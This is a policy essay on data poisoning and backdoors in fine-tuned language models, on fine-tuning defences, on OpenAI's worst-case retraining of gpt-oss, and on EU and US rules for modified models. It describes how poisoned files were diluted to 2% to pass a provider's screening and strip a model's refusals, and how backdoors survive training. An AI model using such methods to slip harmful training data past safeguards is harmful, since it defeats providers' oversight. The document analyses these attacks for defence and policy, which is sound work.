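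It is hard to tell from the published research how much these defences reduce a model's performance, because researchers have tested them in such different ways. Hossain and colleagues counted 24 methods published within about a year and found that more than 60% of them had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other method used. A defence that preserved 95% of performance on film reviews, for example, cannot be ranked against one that preserved 90% on mathematics.

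Their toolkit, SafeTuneBed, puts defences through the same tests. It covers seven tasks, including classifying news, solving mathematical problems and writing database queries, and compares models tuned on clean data with models tuned on data that was 5% or 30% harmful. They used it to compare ordinary low-rank fine-tuning with three defences. Vaccine prepares the model before tuning, Lisa intervenes during training, and SafeLoRA adjusts the parameter changes. The toolkit measures both safety and usefulness, using general tests of knowledge and conversation for the latter, so a defence can't score well merely by making the model useless.

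The harmful share in these files is higher than in most of the attacks that providers worry about. Even the milder version, at 5%, is two and a half times the highest poisoning rate Bowen and colleagues used, and a file that is 30% harmful ought to fail any reasonable screening before training starts. A defence that works at those rates may well work at lower ones, but its effect on honest customers depends on how it treats clean data, so the clean runs matter more for a commercial service.

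One of the toolkit's safety measures is also crude, because it counts an attack as successful whenever an answer contains no refusal keyword. Gibberish therefore counts as a success, and a reply that apologises and then gives dangerous instructions may count as a refusal. To address this, Hossain and colleagues also have another model rate the harmfulness of a sample of answers from 1 to 5.

Most of these defences try to preserve refusals in general, and they may do little against a backdoor. Refusal examples that lack the trigger don't train the model to behave well when the trigger appears, and in Canale's experiments a backdoor usually survived training without its trigger. Sanderson and colleagues had much better results with clean preference training, and a provider could run a short stage of it after every customer's job. This would take extra computing time and would probably not help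 against planted behaviour unrelated to refusals, such as writing web code with a security hole.

Li and colleagues tested defences against attacks at different stages and found that a defence built for one stage rarely works against an attack at another. For example, preparing a model to resist harmful training data may give no protection against poisoned add-on parameters that someone shares for others to attach to their models. Results also depended on the model's design and how much safety training it had already received. A provider that wants broad protection will probably have to combine several defences, and the losses in usefulness from each may add up.

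Model size also complicates these comparisons. Li and colleagues found that the success of attacks did not rise or fall steadily with size. Earlier researchers had reported that in larger models, a backdoor planted in one language transferred almost perfectly to others, but it did not transfer at all in Li and colleagues' tests on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. If a provider develops defences on small models to save money, a defence can appear to work when the attack actually failed because the model was not capable enough. The provider would discover this only by trying the same attack on a larger model.

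## The argument for restricting who may fine-tune frontier models

Providers' checks miss some poisoned models and block some honest customers, so a developer might prefer to let fewer people fine-tune its strongest models. An argument for this based on model size would run as follows:

1. Larger models learn harmful behaviour from less poison.
2. This trend continues up to frontier models.
3. Customers can put poison into a model by fine-tuning it.
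4. Providers' checks miss some of that poison.
5. The harm a poisoned model can do grows with its capability.
6. Therefore, developers should let fewer people fine-tune frontier models.

Bowen and colleagues give evidence for most of the premises but do not conclude that access should be restricted. They ask developers to attack their own fine-tuning services thoroughly before opening them to the public, and to build stronger safeguards. The premises are mostly true, at least in a weakened form, but the case for restricting access depends far more on what a frontier model can do than on how readily it learns from poisoned data.

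### More learned from the same poison

The claim that larger models need less poison goes a little beyond what the fine-tuning experiments showed. Bowen and colleagues gave every model the same amounts of poison and found that larger models learned more from it on average. A larger model would probably need less poison to reach a given score, but their main regression does not estimate how much less.

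For a provider that screens fine-tuning files, it matters how much less poisoned data a larger model needs. Suppose a 72-billion-parameter model stops refusing harmful requests after training on a file of 5,000 examples, 50 of them poisoned. If a trillion-parameter model needs 40, the poisoned share falls from 1% to 0.8%, which would hardly change the screening problem. If it needs five, the share falls to 0.1%, and the file becomes much harder to catch. The projected trend for frontier models is moderate and uncertain, and we cannot tell from it which case to expect.

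Smaller models are also already easy to damage. Ten examples were enough to break down GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards in 2023. If susceptibility were the reason to keep customers from fine-tuning large models, it would also be a reason to keep them from fine-tuning many small ones. A defender of the argument could answer that a small model does less harm once its refusals are gone. That is a good answer, but it relies on the severity of the harm, not on susceptibility increasing with scale.

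### What gets past the checks

Customers can poison a model by fine-tuning it, but attackers can also use other methods. Li and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access: to the training data, to the model's parameters, to add-on parameters that other people download, and to a fine-tuning service. Limiting who may use the service restricts only the last of these, so it would not stop a contractor from supplying poisoned training data.

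Bowen and colleagues showed that a malicious customer could get poisoned data past OpenAI's checks by diluting it. In 2024, the checks rejected a file made up entirely of harmful examples that the researchers had altered to weaken GPT-4o's refusals, but accepted a file in which such examples made up 2% and the rest was harmless. Fine-tuning on the second file produced a version of GPT-4o that refused almost nothing. One of the researchers came up with the attack in a morning and carried it out in an afternoon. The researchers conclude that the safeguards on models open to fine-tuning are "merely barriers to convenience".

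That conclusion is too strong as a general rule, because the value of an imperfect check depends on what the provider does after blocking a job. Suppose a check stops half of all malicious jobs and each attempt is independent. A customer who can try five times has a 97% chance of getting at least one poisoned model. If the provider closes the account after the first blocked job, the chance stays at 50%, unless the customer can easily open another account. But OpenAI's checks also blocked three of Bowen and colleagues' six unpoisoned runs, and a provider with that many false alarms would lose honest customers if it closed accounts after one blocked job.

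### Who gains from greater susceptibility

A malicious customer controls the whole training file and can add more poison if a model needs it. A model that learns from less poison therefore helps them mainly by making the poison easier to hide, which matters only if the amount they need falls from a level that screening would catch to one it would miss. OpenAI's screening let through nearly all of Bowen and colleagues' poisoned files, so a customer using the same poisoning rates had little to gain from using less.

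If a model is more susceptible to poisoning and loses more of its refusals, the provider's tests should also detect the poisoning more easily, unless the planted behaviour is a backdoor.

When a customer deliberately poisons a model, the harm the model could do matters more than how easily it can be poisoned. If half of all poisoned models already get past the checks, greater susceptibility can at most double that share, but the harm one model can do has no such limit. A model that could help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack would be worth restricting even if poisoning it took as much data as poisoning its weaker predecessor.

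Rising susceptibility is a direct problem for the careless customer. The company with the lopsided news archive isn't trying to hide anything, and how it chooses articles determines the share that are slanted. If a new model picks up more of the slant from the same archive, the company gets a more slanted editor without having changed anything. But this is a weak reason to take fine-tuning away from the company, because it would probably accept a warning. Most of the harm also falls on the company and its readers, who are less likely to suffer a catastrophe than the victims of a deliberate attack.

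Restricting fine-tuning would not affect an outsider who poisons pretraining data. The finding that a few hundred documents can plant a simple backdoor during pretraining therefore does not support such a restriction, although headlines about poisoning and model size can give the impression that it does.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer can measure severity directly by fine-tuning its own model to be as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before it published the parameters of gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers had usually tested whether an open-weight model refused harmful requests, which is weak evidence of what it could do after someone else retrained it.

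The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning tools and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. This attacker could collect specialised training data but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers then took the attacker's role and used OpenAI's own training methods to train gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two gpt-oss models.

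The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then tried to add dangerous skills by training the model on specialist biology material while it used a web browser, and on hacking contests, in which players break into practice systems.

Removing the model's refusals and training it to be more skilled had different effects. On one test of long written answers about biological threats, the original model scored zero because it refused, while the retrained model outscored human experts. But the retrained model fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had built training data for that task.

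The researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model released four months earlier. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the two models scored about the same on average. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in cybersecurity or in biology and chemistry.

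OpenAI also asked what the release would add beyond existing open-weight models. On most of the biology tests, another open model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability without greatly advancing the frontier. They say these findings contributed to the decision to publish.

The comparison probably overstates the danger of gpt-oss relative to rival models, because the researchers retrained gpt-oss but not its rivals. The absolute result may understate the danger, since an attacker who found a better method could get more from gpt-oss than OpenAI did. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although SecureBio's part in the tests provides some outside evidence. The result applies to one model from August 2025, and a more capable model would need its own test.

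The method is more useful than the result for the argument about access. It tests the premise that a tuned model's harm grows with its capability, and gives developers a better basis for decisions than parameter count. If a closed model stays below a dangerous level even after its developer has tried its best to make it harmful, there is little reason to stop customers from tuning it. The test can be narrower for a fine-tuning service than for an open-weight release, because the provider decides which training methods customers can use and how much training they can buy.

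### Five ways to limit the danger

Developers have options between offering fine-tuning to everyone and refusing it to everyone. The table compares five of them by their effect in each of the three situations.

| Option | Malicious customer | Careless customer | Outsider poisoning web text | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the service before opening it | Helps if the developer fixes what it finds | Helps if the tests include flawed but innocent files | No effect | Staff time and a later launch |
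| Admit only vetted customers | Keeps many out, but not impostors or stolen accounts | Little effect | No effect | Shuts out small firms and independent researchers |
| Restrict training methods and settings | Makes poisoning harder or less useful | Reduces some accidental damage | No effect | Some legitimate tasks no longer work |
| Offer only smaller or older models | Limits the harm they can do | Uncertain effect on the damage, with less capable models | No effect | Worse results for customers |
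| Offer no outside fine-tuning | Closes this route | Closes this route | No effect | Ends every legitimate use as well |

A developer could test its own service by submitting several kinds of poisoned files at progressively lower poisoning rates to find where its checks fail. It should also submit harmless files to learn how many honest customers it would block. This option burdens legitimate users the least, but it doesn't itself prevent attacks. A developer that finds a weakness it can't fix still has to choose one of the other options. Testers can also miss attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which is a serious limitation when a new attack can take a single day to devise.

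Providers that vet customers check who they are rather than what is in their training files. Microsoft already does something like this by requiring approval for GPT-5. Vetting can keep out people who won't give their names and makes it easier to trace those who cause harm. It does almost nothing to prevent careless mistakes, because a respectable newspaper with a lopsided archive would pass. Small companies without a track record might fail even if their data were sound.

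Providers can restrict the fine-tuning settings that make poisoning easy. Souly and colleagues needed far fewer poisoned examples at a higher learning rate, so capping the rate would force a malicious customer to use more. Providers might also offer training on sample answers more widely than reinforcement learning. Wallace and colleagues briefly tried to improve gpt-oss's hacking skills by training it on sample answers, found this barely effective, and so concentrated on reinforcement learning. But training on sample answers is enough to remove refusals, so restricting reinforcement learning would limit only the skills a customer could add.

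Offering only smaller or older models for fine-tuning limits the harm a poisoned model can do. OpenAI's remaining fine-tuning customers are in roughly this position, since they can tune GPT-4.1 but not GPT-5. The restriction less reliably makes poisoning harder. The smallest Gemma-2 model learned more from poisoned data than other models of its size, so a provider that moved careless customers to a smaller model could make their models easier to poison.

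Refusing all outside fine-tuning is the only option that removes both customer routes on a provider's own service, but it is also the only one that excludes every customer, including legitimate ones such as hospitals as well as fraudsters.

### What a restriction would cost

Restricting fine-tuning would prevent some legitimate uses. A hospital may need reports in a strict format, or a publisher may want a model that writes well in a language with little text on the web. Some customers could get the same result by writing better instructions, which is the reason OpenAI gave customers for closing its fine-tuning service. The loss is greater for customers who have thousands of examples of good work but can't explain what makes them good.

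Restrictions would also hinder outside safety research. Qi, Bowen, Souly, Schreiber and their colleagues could experiment on OpenAI's models only because the company let outsiders fine-tune them. Without that access, the public would have to rely on developers to report weaknesses in their own products. A developer could exempt researchers, but it would be choosing its own critics unless someone independent decided who qualified.

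Another concern is that if only developers can fine-tune the strongest models, they alone will decide which languages, professions and political outlooks those models serve well. Developers of closed models already have much of this power, because they choose how to train the original model and whom to serve. Closing fine-tuning would extend it to the adjustments customers now make for themselves. Restricting access would not reduce the danger from a developer's own staff, who would still be able to fine-tune the models.

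None of these drawbacks is a decisive reason to reject a restriction that prevents mass casualties. But they are strong reasons not to restrict a model whose worst-case version could do little harm, and a reason to prefer vetting or limits on methods when those would be enough.

### Models that anyone can fine-tune

Restricting fine-tuning of closed models prevents harm only if malicious customers can't get an equally harmful model elsewhere. They can fine-tune an open-weight model without hiding poisoned data or passing any tests. Wallace and colleagues note that people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models, with the refusals removed.

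Tampering with an open model can also be cheap. In July 2026, *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人*, an article on the Taiwanese news site TechNews, reported that the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear had poisoned one in an hour for less than $100. According to the headline, larger models are more dangerous. A single demonstration can't establish that trend, but it is better evidence that money is not much of an obstacle.

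How much a restriction achieves therefore depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. After worst-case retraining, the open model gpt-oss came close in biology to o3, a leading closed model, about four months after o3's release. This is a single comparison in one field, made by the company that developed both models, and the gap may be longer or shorter for other skills.

If the gap were always four months, keeping customers from tuning each new frontier model would deny malicious customers its full abilities for about that long. Software companies could use that time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had an equally good tool. But restricting a closed model after open ones had caught up would achieve little and still burden honest customers. So a sensible restriction would apply to the newest models and lapse as equivalents became freely available.

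Restricting access could increase some harms. A careless company that loses access to a closed service may move to an open-weight model, where nobody screens its training file or tests the result. The company with the lopsided archive would then be worse off than before the restriction. Malicious customers who had used a closed service for convenience could also do more harm after switching, because a provider can monitor the output only of models it hosts.

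One could argue that developers should also stop releasing open-weight models, because restrictions on fine-tuning would then last longer. But every developer able to build a comparable model would have to agree, and models already downloaded would remain available. The harm to research and the concentration of power would also spread from a few products to the whole field. A worst-case test before each release is a more limited step, and it is especially important because the developer can't take the parameters back.

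These points suggest a better argument for restricting access. If a fine-tuned model could cause serious harm that no openly available model already makes possible, and the provider's checks cannot reliably stop a malicious customer, the provider should restrict fine-tuning until one of those conditions changes. This argument does not depend on larger models being easier to poison, although that could make the checks less reliable.

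### European law on modified models

Legislators have focused more on who is responsible for a modified model than on who may modify one. The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Orrick, points out that the Act itself does not settle who is responsible after someone else fine-tunes the model.

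The European Commission's guidelines try to fill this gap. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Customers often don't know that figure for a closed model. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that if they can't estimate it either, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced models, and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for others.

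Almost no customer of a fine-tuning service would reach the threshold. Fine-tuning a model takes roughly as much computing power per token as pretraining it, so a customer fine-tuning a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 5 trillion to reach the threshold. The largest file that Microsoft accepts holds about 130 million tokens, at four bytes each, so the customer would have to train on it nearly 40,000 times. Yet removing a model's refusals can take only ten examples. The threshold is therefore almost unrelated to whether a modified model is dangerous, though it may be a sensible way to decide who must write documentation.

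A customer who did cross the threshold would mostly have to document the changes and the new training data. But if the model is one with systemic risk, the customer must meet all the obligations for such models, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), further training by the original developer, or on its behalf, never creates a new model under the guidelines. This leaves some doubt about whether customers of fine-tuning services can become providers, since they supply the data but the developer does the training. A customer does not become a provider if the job is below the threshold.

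The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it against attacks and reduce risks to the public, including risks from its use. Misuse through the developer's own fine-tuning service arguably falls under this duty. The developer can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or by other means, which it must justify to the Commission. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. But neither the one-third rule nor the duty to reduce risks specifies who may fine-tune a model. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

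### Three American states

California's *SB 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use nearly identical definitions. The laws apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's amended law and the Illinois act both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

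Under all three laws, a developer "deploys" a frontier model when it makes the model available for others to use or modify, so opening a fine-tuning service or publishing the parameters would normally count. The developer must publish a report on the model when deploying it, and a large developer's report must summarize its assessment of catastrophic risks. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. In Illinois, that duty and a yearly independent audit begin in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the state as the first to require such audits.

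The laws let each developer set its own rules on who may fine-tune its models. If a company's framework said that only vetted customers could fine-tune its strongest model, the company would have to follow that rule. In New York, the penalty for violating its own framework could be up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company that made no such commitment would face no specific limit on who could fine-tune its models.

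The laws also cover only part of the danger. A "catastrophic risk" has to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The definition also limits the kind of harm. Expert-level help with a biological weapon counts, but a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. A fine-tuned model that only helped a human hacker would probably fall outside the definition, as would one that slanted a newspaper's articles or helped a fraudster cheat a few hundred people.

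Fine-tuning counts towards the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) warns that later training could push a model past that threshold even if pretraining did not. The laws count the modifications that "the developer applies" to an earlier model. This wording is clear enough when a company continues to train its own model, but less clear when someone else modifies an open-weight model already close to the threshold.

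An amendment in the Illinois General Assembly would have addressed this. Under it, the original developer would not have counted as the developer of a version modified by an unaffiliated person, and that person would have counted as a frontier developer if the modified version met the definition. The enacted text contains neither provision. An earlier California bill included a numerical rule. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would have covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is 30% of the threshold in the current state laws, so, like the EU's one-third rule, it would have missed almost every ordinary fine-tuning job.

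In all three states, giving someone access to a frontier model mainly to evaluate it does not count as deploying it. In Illinois, neither does giving access for research. New York also exempts academic research at its accredited universities. A developer that closed fine-tuning to the public could therefore keep it open to outside safety researchers without triggering the reports that come with deployment, though these provisions do not oblige it to.

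### What researchers and companies propose

The proposals closest to this argument come from people who run fine-tuning experiments. Bowen and colleagues propose testing fine-tuning services with attacks, and Wallace and colleagues offer a worst-case test as guidance for future open-weight releases. A developer would learn from either one how dangerous access could be. Both proposals leave the developer to decide who gets access.

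Legislators could make such tests compulsory without deciding who may fine-tune. The state laws already require large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and a modest amendment could require those assessments to cover versions fine-tuned by the developer to be as harmful as possible. An auditor could then check whether a developer that found a serious danger had restricted access accordingly. However, the present threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would exclude small models, even those with dangerous abilities.
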